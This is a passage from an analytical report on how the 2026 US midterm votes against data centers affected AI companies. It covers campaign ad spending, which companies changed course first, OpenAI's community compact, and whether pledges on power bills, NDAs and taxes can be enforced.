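A Republican could also vote for a ban without breaking with the party. In August, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, called for a moratorium until the state passed new laws, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). His opponent, Amy Acton, supported a moratorium too, so the issue is less likely to have decided the governor's race, even though data centers lost heavily on the same ballots.

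### The $173 million in advertising

Campaigns clearly thought the issue could win votes. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centers during the general election, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact reported in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Democrats spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. More than half of the total went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

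Nearly all the ads were negative. AdImpact could not identify one that made an overtly positive case for data centers, though it presumably did not count the Data Center Coalition's ads.

The parties' spending on ads that mentioned data centers had been much closer earlier in the year. From January to August, these ads cost a little over $22 million for Republican candidates and more than $21 million for Democratic ones, and their message was largely the same, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Democrats then spent far more than Republicans. In Ohio they spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing, and Brown's ads called the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio".

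Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The group, which campaigns against the largest technology companies, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message without testing it first. This argument is reasonable, but it shows only what the campaigns expected. Shortly before the vote, operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that attacks on data centers were performing poorly.

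The results are also mixed. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, reported that Democrats who emphasized the issue in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. The message may have failed, but campaigns also spend the most in close races, so Democrats who were going to win comfortably had less need for the ads. The magazine suggested that so many Republicans had turned against data centers that Democrats had trouble standing out.

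Pennsylvania helps separate the two explanations because the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, attacked the Democratic incumbent, Josh Shapiro, over data centers. She said he had "lit the fuse on the chaos" in communities facing new ones, Fortune (2026) reported. Shapiro had declared the state "all in on AI" in 2025, though he later called for new guardrails. Democrats still kept the governorship, and Shapiro should have had more trouble if data centers had mattered more to voters than party.

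Hinojosa may have gained more from the issue. She ran a television ad in rural Texas, where Republicans usually win easily, that accused Greg Abbott of "selling you out" to data center companies. But Abbott had moved against data centers himself by election day, and a Democrat was also winning the state's Senate race. The issue probably added to Hinojosa's vote, but nobody has shown that she would have lost without it.

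### The AI super PACs

Leading the Future, the super PAC that the Brockmans helped fund, achieved little in its first midterms. It and its affiliates spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, put a lot of its effort into Ohio, where voters sided against data centers on every local measure and Brown won.

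AI super PAC money may have hurt some candidates. In North Carolina's first congressional district, an ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Curi reported that Democratic groups also attacked House Republicans for a 2025 vote that would have severely weakened state AI laws, and that challengers beat incumbents in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Two candidates backed by AI safety advocates, Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Matt Little in Minnesota, won or were close to winning.

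Still, this is weaker evidence than the local measures, because in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, money spent on Republicans would have done badly whatever its purpose. The same is true of Musk's much larger donations to Republicans. The super PACs' losses do suggest that companies can't count on campaign spending to protect their projects, even if voters were mostly thinking about Trump.

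### Voters who want data centers elsewhere

Some people who vote against a data center in their town don't mind the country having more of them. Lundry reported that a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters found 40 percent in favor of data centers nationally and 40 percent against. When asked about data centers in New Jersey, 52 percent were opposed, and 65 percent opposed them in their own town.

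At least a quarter of those voters therefore opposed a data center in their town but did not oppose data centers nationally. Many of them may have had no opinion on the national question. Still, at least 5 percent must have favored data centers nationally and opposed one at home.

This is better news for the companies than a rejection of AI would be, and it fits Sam Altman's remark that the US has plenty of space. But in a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings, only 14 percent of respondents were willing to live close to a data center. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent of voters said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves. Moving a project to another town would not address that complaint if officials there also approved it before residents had a say.

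## Which company moved first, and whether the vote moved it

On 5 November, two days after the election, Implicator.ai published Marcus Schuler's comparison of reactions from companies such as OpenAI and Meta and individuals such as Musk. It included a column headed "Change of course?". Schuler used timestamps to order the reactions and concluded that OpenAI had moved first.

The verdict is reasonable if only a broad set of new promises counts as a move. But OpenAI had been planning its promises since well before the election, so the order of the announcements can't show whether the vote changed anyone's mind. Vantage, a data center developer, was probably the first company known to have changed its plans because of the vote.

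### Who was first depends on what counts

Musk was first if any public remark counts. His posts about space lasers and orbital data centers were up shortly before 1:15 a.m. Eastern time on 4 November, about 28 hours before Axios reported OpenAI's compact. But the posts were jokes that announced no decision, so they needed much less preparation than a policy would.

OpenAI probably made the first new commitment. Engadget had reported it by 7:37 a.m. Eastern time on 5 November, in Moon's *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact* (2026). Google made a narrower pledge the same day, Deutscher reported that evening. It said it would pay the full electricity costs of a new $17 billion data center in Wyoming and finance the related grid upgrades. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, called OpenAI the first major AI company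 to agree to pay since the count, without mentioning Google. Google's pledge is easier to check because it concerns one named project, while OpenAI's compact covers campuses it has yet to build.

It is harder to say which company first departed from an earlier position, because much of the compact was not new. OpenAI, for example, had promised in January to pay for its power. The clearest change was in OpenAI's position on NDAs. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026), OpenAI said it would "no longer" use them with public officials when discussing future sites, which implies that it had done so before. But Amazon and Google had already made promises about NDAs by the end of October.

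Vantage gave up its existing plan for Oregon, Ohio, after the vote there. In Hubbard, Ohio, a ban won by 76 to 24 percent. The mayor has since said that a proposed 300-megawatt project is dead, Gioino reported. In both places the vote changed what a developer was allowed to build, which is a more direct influence than persuading a company to be a better neighbor.

The table gives the first known case of each kind between the election and early December.

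| Company | Remark about the vote | New commitment to communities | Departure from an earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 November, Lehane's post | 5 November, the compact | 5 November, on NDAs |
| Google | None known | 5 November, power costs in Wyoming | None known |
| Vantage | By 5 November | None known | By 5 November, on its project in Oregon, Ohio |
| Musk and SpaceX | 4 November, Musk's posts | None known | None known |
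| Amazon | None known | None with a certain date | None known |
| Meta | None known | None known | None known |
| Microsoft and Oracle | None known | None known | None known |

Musk's post about orbit does not count as a change of position, because SpaceX had already applied in January for permission to launch orbital data centers. Amazon's entry is uncertain because its post about free community college in Virginia is undated, though the program was part of the October announcement.

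The order changes again if commitments made before the election count. On electricity costs, the issue that worries voters most, Microsoft moved before OpenAI. It promised in January, about ten months before the vote, to ask for rates that covered its full costs. OpenAI followed later that month, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in February, according to Deutscher.

### Weaknesses of the ranking

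Two days is a very short time to judge whether a company has changed course. Deciding to move a campus or renegotiate a power contract takes months, and a company would usually tell its lawyers and the utility long before the public. The ranking could therefore reflect only remarks, legal obstacles and announcements that were already prepared, such as OpenAI's.

Schuler also counted silence as no change, which is a sensible default when nothing else is known but can easily be wrong. Meta has good reason to keep quiet about Piqua whatever it plans to do there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had no earnings call on which analysts could ask about the vote until the new year, because they usually report results in late October and late January.

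The table above lists "none known" for remarks about the vote by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, but they had a voice in the argument through a trade group, the Data Center Coalition. According to *Data Centers Strike Back* (Crawford, 2026), Amazon's cloud business leads the coalition's board, which also includes senior people from the other three companies. The coalition's advertisements, which promised jobs, lower bills and clean energy, were on television in Washington after the election.

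Comparing individuals with companies causes a different problem, because a chief executive can post a joke without consulting anyone, while a company's promise normally needs approval from several departments. It would be fairer to compare Musk with Altman and SpaceX with OpenAI. Musk commented 12 days before Altman, whose first reported remarks on the subject came on 16 November. OpenAI responded, but SpaceX is not known to have said anything.

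The comparison also included a mocking award, so Schuler may not have meant it as a careful measurement. It is still a useful record of what was publicly visible after two days, but the "Change of course?" column is not evidence of what the companies had decided.

### Whether the vote caused OpenAI's pledges

The election result may have pushed OpenAI into the compact, OpenAI may have expected the result and prepared for it, or the company may have planned to publish these pledges around then regardless.

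The election result does not seem to have caused the companies' response, because the main elements were public before the vote on 3 November and the companies that lost the most did not concede the most. On 1 November, VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI would start a policy campaign "right after" the election, including community compacts, proposed state legislation and the name "AI compute campuses". Lehane called election day an "electoral portal from one era to the next". VandeHei and Allen also reported that his team had been stockpiling policy proposals since August, some of them repackaged from earlier ones.

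Amazon and Meta had the largest known losses on 3 November, and neither is known to have offered anything new in response. OpenAI is not known to have lost a site that day, yet it published by far the longest list of promises. If companies were making concessions in proportion to their losses, Amazon and Meta would have promised more than OpenAI.

On the day before the vote, OpenAI announced another piece of the compact, a "Grid Protectors Program" under which it would cut electricity use at the US campuses it directly develops when extreme weather or another emergency strained the grid. Geman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* that the program would extend OpenAI's existing arrangement in Effingham County, Georgia, where the agreed cuts could equal the power use of roughly 700,000 homes. OpenAI would agree with each utility on the size, speed and length of the cuts.

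This was a change for the industry. Data center operators used to insist on "five nines", or 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that another large company had still been defending this standard about a year earlier, but that he did not think anybody was doing so now. He attributed the shift to new thinking in the industry, better technology and feedback from communities. If he was sincere about the feedback, residents had influenced OpenAI before any ballots were counted.

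OpenAI also told Gioino that the compact had been months in the making and mostly put in writing what the company was already promising at its campuses. That makes the compact look less like a concession to voters, though OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid seeming to act under pressure. The description is odd for the electricity pledge, which OpenAI had already published in January.

The result could still have changed some details, since the 1 November report did not mention financial assurances, noise studies or NDAs. Gioino noted that OpenAI's financial safeguard matched the one voters in Perry, Ohio, had approved two days earlier. But the Perry measure had to be written well before election day, so OpenAI could have read it before the vote. Two days would also have been very little time to draft and approve such a promise. Only a draft from before 3 November could settle the matter,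 and none is public.

The third explanation, that the pledges had nothing to do with the election, accounts for much of their content. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) traces them from the January Stargate plan through the commitments in Georgia and Ohio. OpenAI called the compact its next step after discussions with residents and local leaders. It had already made promises in January, July and August, so it might well have made more in November even without the vote.

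This explanation does not account for the date, because OpenAI had planned its campaign around the election. Some of its proposals also suited the Congress it expected. EconoTimes reported that the blueprint asks Congress to restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity, which Republicans had cut in 2025 and Democrats would be more likely to bring back. This is weak evidence, since a company that needs this much power would want the incentives under any Congress. But together with the 1 November report, it makes anticipation of the election the most likely explanation for the package and its timing.

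VandeHei and Allen expected Democrats to win the House, but Democrats also won the Senate, and data centers lost almost every local measure. Because the defeat was worse than expected, a company reacting to it would have had reason to offer more than it had planned. OpenAI's announcement closely followed the plan reported on 1 November, and there is no sign that the result led OpenAI to add anything.

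A vote can influence companies before it happens. OpenAI would have had less reason to prepare the compact if it had expected voters to welcome data centers, and the same is probably true of the funds that Meta and Amazon announced in August and October. But these companies had been reading polls and facing angry council meetings all year, and Ohio alone had more than 125 local moratoriums before anyone voted. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of the coming election from that of local opposition.

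Google's Wyoming pledge fits the third explanation better. A $17 billion data center takes much longer than two days to plan, and by November companies routinely promised to pay for the power when they announced one. Google could have chosen the date with the election in mind, but no known evidence shows that it did.

The coalition's Virginia advertisements began eight days before the vote, although Crawford presented the coalition's advertisements as the industry's answer to the "crushing defeat" of its candidates. The television station's filing, which Crawford cited, shows that the Virginia campaign had booked 267 spots for $243,425, to run from 26 October to 15 November. A viewer who first noticed one in mid-November would probably have taken it for a response to the vote.

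### What happened after 5 November

Observing the companies for a month instead of two days adds only a little information. The table lists the main later events at the companies, with an assessment of whether each was a response to the vote.

| Date | Event | A response to the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November | OpenAI's finance chief says it will press ahead with its expansion | Yes, though probably aimed at investors |
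| 6 November | Amazon opens two technology rooms in Ohio | Probably not; it would have planned them earlier |
| 16 November | Altman says the industry's engagement with communities is not working | Probably, but with no new commitment |
| About 23 November | Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia | No |
| 25 November | The FCC approves SpaceX's orbital data centers | No; SpaceX applied in January |
| By 1 December | SpaceX's Colossus 2 draws power from the public grid | No known connection |

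None of these events gave communities a promise they did not already have on 5 November. Friar's interview is the most informative, because in it OpenAI came closer than any other large company to directly answering the "Change of course?" question. She said OpenAI would keep investing. Reuters described the company as moving quickly to counter fears that the new Congress could slow the industry's growth. Friar spoke on a business channel the day after technology shares fell steeply, so investors were probably her main audience.

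OpenAI offered communities better terms on Thursday and told investors on Friday that it had not changed its expansion plans. The two messages are consistent if the company thinks the new terms will cost it much less than not building. A resident who voted for fewer data centers, rather than better ones, would find them harder to reconcile.

### Anthropic, AMD and Nvidia

Neither Anthropic nor its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is known to have commented on the data center votes by early December. Anthropic has a lot at stake because it will be the main user of Nexus Hubbard, the 6.4-gigawatt site in Texas. Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new projects in the state, and whether it would affect the site depends on how lawmakers define "new".

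Anthropic may have felt less need to speak because it had made its electricity pledge in February, though this is a generous reading, since OpenAI had made its own pledge even earlier and still repeated it. Anthropic also relies on other companies to build and run much of its capacity, so it can leave the local argument to them, at least until residents ask which company's AI a site is for.

Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, is not known to have commented on the votes either. Nor is Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, AMD's much larger rival. Both companies sell chips to the builders and seldom need a permit from a town, so their silence is less surprising than Meta's. If a customer can't build in Ohio, they can still sell it chips as long as it can build somewhere else, such as Wyoming or abroad.

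Nvidia has a stake in whether OpenAI's site in Pike County gets built on time because it invested in SB Energy. In September, Nvidia, Google and the energy software company Emerald AI started a consortium for data centers that can reduce their power use. Deutscher linked OpenAI's similar pledge to the consortium. Like the other companies, Nvidia took its most relevant step before the election.

Huang, who had left Nvidia, returned around 23 November after the White House tried to get him back, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘Brace for Impact’ in AI. Nvidia, Tariffs, Founders & Climate*. Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent that Monday, adding more than $1 trillion to its value. Because of that swing, the company's share price over the month can't be used to measure how the votes affected it.

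### How investors reacted

Investors reacted before any company had made a promise, but they disagreed about what the election meant. On 4 November, shares of Amazon rose 8 percent, Apple 7 percent and Google 6 percent, while those of Tesla, SpaceX and companies that supply data centers and power fell, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Data-Center Foes Take Congress; 40% of Capacity in Pause States* (2026), an AI news briefing that drew on CNBC. David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan, attributed the split to the prospect of divided government.

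The rise in Apple's shares supports Kelly, because Apple builds far fewer AI data centers than Amazon or Google, yet its shares rose more than Google's and nearly as much as Amazon's. Data centers alone would not explain that. The fall in suppliers' shares is easier to connect with the ballot measures, because suppliers lose sales if their customers build less.

SpaceX's shares fell after the election. If investors had believed that restrictions on the ground would make orbital data centers more valuable, the result should have helped the shares. The fall is only weak evidence against Musk's argument, because SpaceX also has data centers on the ground and Musk had just spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting the party that lost.

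OpenAI published its compact on the morning of 5 November, before the Nasdaq fell steeply that day, so the fall cannot have prompted the compact. It may have influenced what Friar said the next day.

By 9 November, at least one commentator, Parekh (2026), was calmer. His newsletter post *AI* called the sell-off the steepest technology rout since the pandemic but argued that the build-out "bends, it doesn’t break". Demand for AI had not changed, he wrote, and most of the construction planned for 2027 was already under way. Ghosts in the Machine also reported that analysts expected the restrictions to affect mainly projects due in 2028. If they are right, November was too early to look for a change of course, because the vote could most easily alter decisions about sites where construction has not started.

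## Whether the pledges meet voters' demands

The companies have answered complaints about electricity bills in some detail, and most have promised to cut back on secret agreements with local officials. They have offered much less on taxes and noise. None is known to have promised to keep a set distance from homes, or to stay away from a town that votes no.

Many of the promises would also be hard to enforce. Residents usually can't sue a company for breaking a promise it made in a blog post, so enforcement largely depends on which promises are written into contracts, permits, electricity rates or laws.

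### What voters asked for and what companies offered

The ballot measures were mostly meant to limit the number of data centers rather than improve them, and only the one in Perry, Ohio, set financial terms for developers. A water plan won't satisfy someone who voted for a ban because they don't want a data center at all. But many voters had specific complaints, and companies can address those.

Winning candidates were often more specific. Gina Hinojosa wants a moratorium, an end to tax breaks, and tighter rules on water and power, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*. James Talarico, the Democrat who won Texas's Senate race, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Ruddock cites a projection that the exemption's cost is approaching $3.3 billion. Hinojosa and the legislature will decide whether to end it, since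 a US senator has no vote on a state tax. Ruddock also reports that Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree, Maine's incoming governor, have called for statewide pauses in construction.

Residents also complained about secrecy, noise and how close the sites are to homes. Closeness to homes was Trey Dockendorf's main objection in Sunbury. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin, claimed the right to refuse a large project.

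The table compares these demands with what each company has offered. A dash means no specific commitment is known, although a company may have made one at a particular site without much publicity. All seven companies also signed a White House pledge on electricity costs.

| Company | Power bills | Tax breaks | Secret deals | Water and noise | Distance from homes and schools | Local right to refuse |
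|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pay its full costs and give financial assurances | Wants rules for disclosing and recovering them | No NDAs with officials, with exceptions | Water plans; noise studies | – | – |
| Meta | Keep energy prices from rising | – | – | Money for water projects in Lebanon, Indiana | – | – |
| SpaceX | White House pledge only | – | – | Remove temporary turbines in Southaven | – | – |
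| Amazon | Minimum payments in Indiana | – | No NDAs with government agencies | Publish water use | – | – |
| Google | Pay full costs in Wyoming | Full property tax on land and buildings at new campuses | Stop requiring officials to sign NDAs | Replenish more water than it uses | – | – |
| Microsoft | Ask for rates that cover its full costs | Give up a few local breaks | No NDAs with local governments | General promise of environmental work | – | – |
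| Oracle | Separate rate in Wisconsin | – | – | Water-saving designs at OpenAI's sites | – | – |

Water may be the easiest of these demands to meet. OpenAI cites the mayor of Abilene, Texas, as saying that the Stargate site there will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. Noise has had less attention. OpenAI will publish noise studies, but no company is known to have promised a maximum noise level at the edge of its land, which a neighbor could measure.

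Keeping buildings a set distance from the edge of a site would use up land. A strip 500 feet wide around the edge would take up about 23 percent of a square site of 1,500 acres, the size of Meta's campus in Lebanon, and about 46 percent of a square site of 320 acres, the area rezoned in Harwood. That may be one reason companies haven't promised a minimum distance, though they could put ponds, roads and parking in the strip.

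Companies would find it harder to grant communities the right to refuse a data center. OpenAI promises early consultation, and the Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's policy blueprint would give communities a "voice". A company could also promise not to apply for permits where the council or the voters have said no. The promise would matter most where residents cannot force a vote themselves. But it would let any town veto a project worth billions of dollars, and no company is likely to offer it while short of sites.

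### How one campus can raise everyone's bill

Utilities typically recover what they spend on equipment through the rates they charge all their customers, as a news article republished by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) explained. That works well enough when demand grows slowly and many customers share the new equipment, but it is riskier when a utility builds for a single customer that might not turn up.

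Suppose a utility builds a power plant and a transmission line for a campus that has asked for 500 megawatts. Repaying the investment, with interest and the utility's profit, costs $100 million a year, or $200,000 per megawatt. The utility has 500,000 other customers, and the regulator lets it divide any shortfall equally among them.

| What happens that year | Campus pays | Other customers pay | Extra on each monthly bill |
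|---|---|---|---|
| Campus uses all 500 megawatts | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Campus uses 200, with no minimum payment | $40 million | $60 million | $10.00 |
| Campus uses 200 but must pay for at least 80 percent | $80 million | $20 million | $3.33 |
| Campus is a year late, with no minimum payment | Nothing | $100 million | $16.67 |
| Campus is a year late but must pay for at least 80 percent | $80 million | $20 million | $3.33 |

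In practice, the utility might find another customer for the power, or the regulator might make the utility's shareholders absorb part of the loss. But the example shows how a company can truthfully say that it pays for all the electricity it uses, as the campus in the second row does, while its neighbors' bills go up.

A minimum-payment contract prevents most of this. The 80 percent in the table is the share that Amazon guarantees to Indiana Michigan Power, and a minimum of 100 percent would remove the shortfall. Payments have to start on an agreed date, because if they start when the campus opens, a delay costs the developer nothing. They also have to last until the utility recovers its costs. If that takes 30 years and the developer signs for 15, other customers carry the risk for the second half. Like OpenAI's "financial assurances", the payments also need a deposit or bank guarantee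 behind them in case the developer goes bankrupt.

A special tariff serves the same purpose for every large customer at once. It is a published set of rates and conditions, usually approved by a state regulator, for anyone who wants more than a certain amount of power. It can include minimum payments, deposits and a fee for leaving early. Its main advantage over a contract is that it also covers developers who would never have volunteered for such terms.

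Neither arrangement stops a large customer from pushing up the price of power in a shared market. The White House said in its March fact sheet that an intervention in PJM, the regional market that includes Ohio and Virginia, would protect residents from price spikes. *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (White House, 2026) says data center companies will pay for the new power plants whether or not they use them. If the plants are built, the extra supply should help with prices, but households could pay more for several years before then.

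### What three senators found

The best evidence of how companies understand their own promises comes from an investigation by three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, who began writing to companies in December 2025. In its reply of 12 January, Google (2026) described a "responsible growth policy" and its efforts to make the grid more reliable. Later that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) acknowledged the companies' new commitments to pay their "fair share", but said that these did not explain how the companies would bear the full cost of data centers.

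The senators' final report came out in October, less than four weeks before the election. *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026) reports that it accused the companies of misleading the public about costs and benefits. The senators had a political interest in harsh findings, but the most damaging findings are about what the companies themselves told the senators. *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Popli's article, lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix. OpenAI, Oracle and xAI were not among them.

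None of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for all new energy infrastructure needed only because of its data centers. They said they would cover the direct costs of serving their sites, but that other customers could also benefit from new power plants and lines.

The companies have a point. Suppose a utility builds a $500 million line for a data center, and a nearby suburb ends up using a fifth of it. The company would pay the whole $500 million under the senators' principle, but might pay $400 million under its own. The lower amount seems fair if the suburb needed a line anyway, but if it didn't, its residents would be paying $100 million for something they would not have bought. A promise to pay "our full costs" can therefore mean different amounts, and regulators will have to decide case by case how much a company owes.

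Louisiana may provide an early test. The utility Entergy wants to buy a power plant in Richland Parish, and analysts mainly attribute the deal to Meta's data center there. The data center should eventually draw 4,500 megawatts, about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. InternetUA reports an estimate that the purchase could add $8 to $13 to the average Entergy customer's monthly bill. Meta denied that its project was responsible for those costs. If bills rise, Meta will have to persuade people that Entergy would have wanted the plant anyway before it can say it kept Mark Zuckerberg's August promise on energy prices.

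The senators thought the most valuable tax break was often the sales tax exemption for computers, not the property tax exemption. They estimated that graphics processors, the main AI chips, account for about 39 percent of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data center. At that share, a $10 billion data center would contain $3.9 billion of these chips, and a 6 percent sales tax on them would raise $234 million, 29 times what Meta offered Piqua for emergency services. No company is known to have offered to give up the exemption altogether. Warren claimed in the headline of her news release, listed by Targeted News Service, that companies would continue "seeking tax breaks".

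The report also weakens the usual defense of tax breaks. Developers tend to cite construction jobs when they ask for incentives, and several companies would not give the senators full figures on permanent staff. Those that did reported about one permanent worker per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site, which uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes, would employ about 100 people, as Tom's Hardware also noted in *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*. The largest campuses may employ fewer people per megawatt. OpenAI expects 2,500 long-term jobs from 8 gigawatts in Pike County, or about one for every three megawatts.

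### Secret agreements

Companies have moved furthest on NDAs. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities where they could identify a data center, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Microsoft said around March that it would stop signing them with local governments. At an Ohio legislative hearing soon afterward, representatives of Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise and said NDAs were still necessary for developing sites, Bisnow reported.

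Amazon had changed its position on NDAs by October. The senators' report still listed Google and Meta as unwilling to give up NDAs at the local level, but two weeks later Levy and Huamani described a promise from Google to stop requiring officials to sign them. Google may have changed its policy in between, or the two accounts may describe different promises. Meta is the only one of the four companies with no known commitment on NDAs. Piqua is a good example of what residents dislike about secrecy.

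Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout* (2026) objects that NDAs can keep residents out of the discussion until a developer has its approvals. Developers told Spotlight PA (2026) that such agreements are common in their industries. Companies have legitimate reasons to use them, since a landowner who learns that Meta is the buyer will probably ask for more money. But this justifies secrecy only until the company has an option to buy the land, not until after the council has voted.

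The new promises also leave a large gap. Bisnow reported that many developers have signed NDAs with their future tenants, which forbid them to name the tenant even after announcing the data center. An AI company could therefore stop asking mayors for secrecy and still have the developer keep its name secret. OpenAI's promise covers agreements with public officials, so it doesn't clearly rule this out.

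Towns can stop these NDAs without waiting for the companies, because each one needs an official's signature. Wisconsin Watch (2026) pointed out that local governments had received less attention than Microsoft for their part in these agreements. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* recommends that towns pass ordinances that bar them from signing. An ordinance would also help a council that doesn't want to annoy a developer, since it could say that it had no choice. Pennsylvania's House has passed at least one bill against NDAs, but the state Senate had not taken it up by August.

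On 7 December, Representative Jamie Raskin questioned Musk's company about nondisclosure agreements that had kept details of its Memphis and Southaven projects from residents, according to Common Dreams' *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (2026).

### The White House pledge

The broadest promise on electricity bills came eight months before the election. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the cloud companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*. It is the only known promise that xAI, now part of SpaceX, has made about other people's bills.

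The pledge is strong on paper. The Trump White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) says the signers "guarantee" that their data centers will not increase household electricity costs. They promise to build, bring or buy the new power they need and to pay for all the upgrades needed to deliver it. They also promise to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not". That last promise would cover the whole shortfall in the worked example. Companies that have signed it can hardly call OpenAI's later promise of financial assurances unreasonable.

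The proclamation has no procedure for checking whether a company has kept its word and no penalty for one that hasn't. It makes the commitments national policy but does not tell any agency to enforce them. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the approach as companies making their own commitments instead of new laws requiring them to act. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls the agreement non-regulatory.

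The answers the senators published in October make the lack of checking look worse. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed a promise to pay for every upgrade needed "to service their data centers", but then declined to agree that they should pay for everything their data centers made necessary. They could argue that the two positions are consistent because a power line that also serves a suburb is not only for the data center, and nobody can show that they are wrong without an agreed method for dividing costs.

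Outsiders also lack data on how much electricity data centers use. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators asked the federal Energy Information Administration about its plans to survey that use, and argued that annual disclosures would help make sure companies kept their promises to pay. Warren's office said that without this information, policymakers and communities were "operating in the dark". OpenAI's promise to publish electricity use for each site and Amazon's annual reports would help, but neither would show a household how much of its bill came from a data center.

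In July, Trump announced almost 200 more signers, including most Republican governors. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. Critics told Guillén that a voluntary pledge was more of a photo opportunity. The utilities that signed may matter more than the governors, because a company can't get a separate rate unless a utility agrees to it. American Electric Power (AEP), the Tennessee Valley Authority and Indiana Michigan Power all signed, according to the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026). These utilities supply or will supply OpenAI's site in Pike County, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and Amazon's sites in Indiana.

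Congress has not turned the pledge into law. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the similarly named Ratepayer Protection Act, InternetUA reported. The bill was weaker than the pledge in one respect, because it would only have required state regulators to consider charging data centers for the cost of their power, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Democratic senator Martin Heinrich blocked it on 17 September because it did not go far enough, and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. The House bill failed again on 30 September, Sivak and Merino (2026) reported in *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*. Democrats will soon control both houses and can try to pass the stronger bill they said they wanted, but they will need Trump's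 signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Who could make a company keep its word

Who can enforce a promise depends on the legal form it takes. The table gives the usual position in the US, but state laws vary and a document's wording can change the answer.

| Form | Who could act if the company failed | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Usually nobody in the town; possibly a state attorney general | Sue if the statement was deceptive |
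| Contract with a town | The town; residents only if the contract gives them rights | Sue for money or for a court order |
| Permit condition | The city, county or state agency; sometimes neighbors | Refuse, suspend or revoke the permit, or seek fines |
| Utility tariff | The utility and the state regulator; customers can complain to the regulator | Charge the minimum, keep the deposit or refuse service |
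| State law | A state agency or the attorney general; residents if the law allows it | Seek penalties or a court order |

Most of what companies announced in 2026 belongs in the first row. Breaking a public promise could still hurt a company that wants to build in other towns, because opponents there would bring it up. But this pressure is weakest once a campus is finished and the company has no plans to build nearby.

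A contract is better, but it depends on the town's willingness to enforce it. A village of a few thousand people may hesitate to sue the company that pays much of its property tax. Contracts also bind both sides, so the agreements Piqua signed may protect Meta from the city's voters.

Permits give local officials the most power before construction, when officials can still refuse them. Permits can also let other people act if officials won't. The Clean Air Act, for example, allows private groups to sue, and the NAACP used it to sue xAI over its turbines. OpenAI's noise studies alone would only show residents how loud the site was, but a town could enforce a maximum noise level if it made the studies and that limit conditions of the building permit.

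Tariffs are probably the most useful form of commitment on electricity bills, and the election affected them directly. In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the five-member Public Service Commission and will control it for the first time since 1996, Ruddock reported. The commission regulates Georgia Power, which has agreed to supply OpenAI's campus in Effingham County. Its decisions about how to divide the utility's costs could matter more to residents there than anything in a community compact.

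State laws can apply to every developer, including those that have made no pledges. But they are hard to pass, as Ohio's failed attempt in June showed, and a later legislature can repeal them.

### OpenAI's answer to the critics

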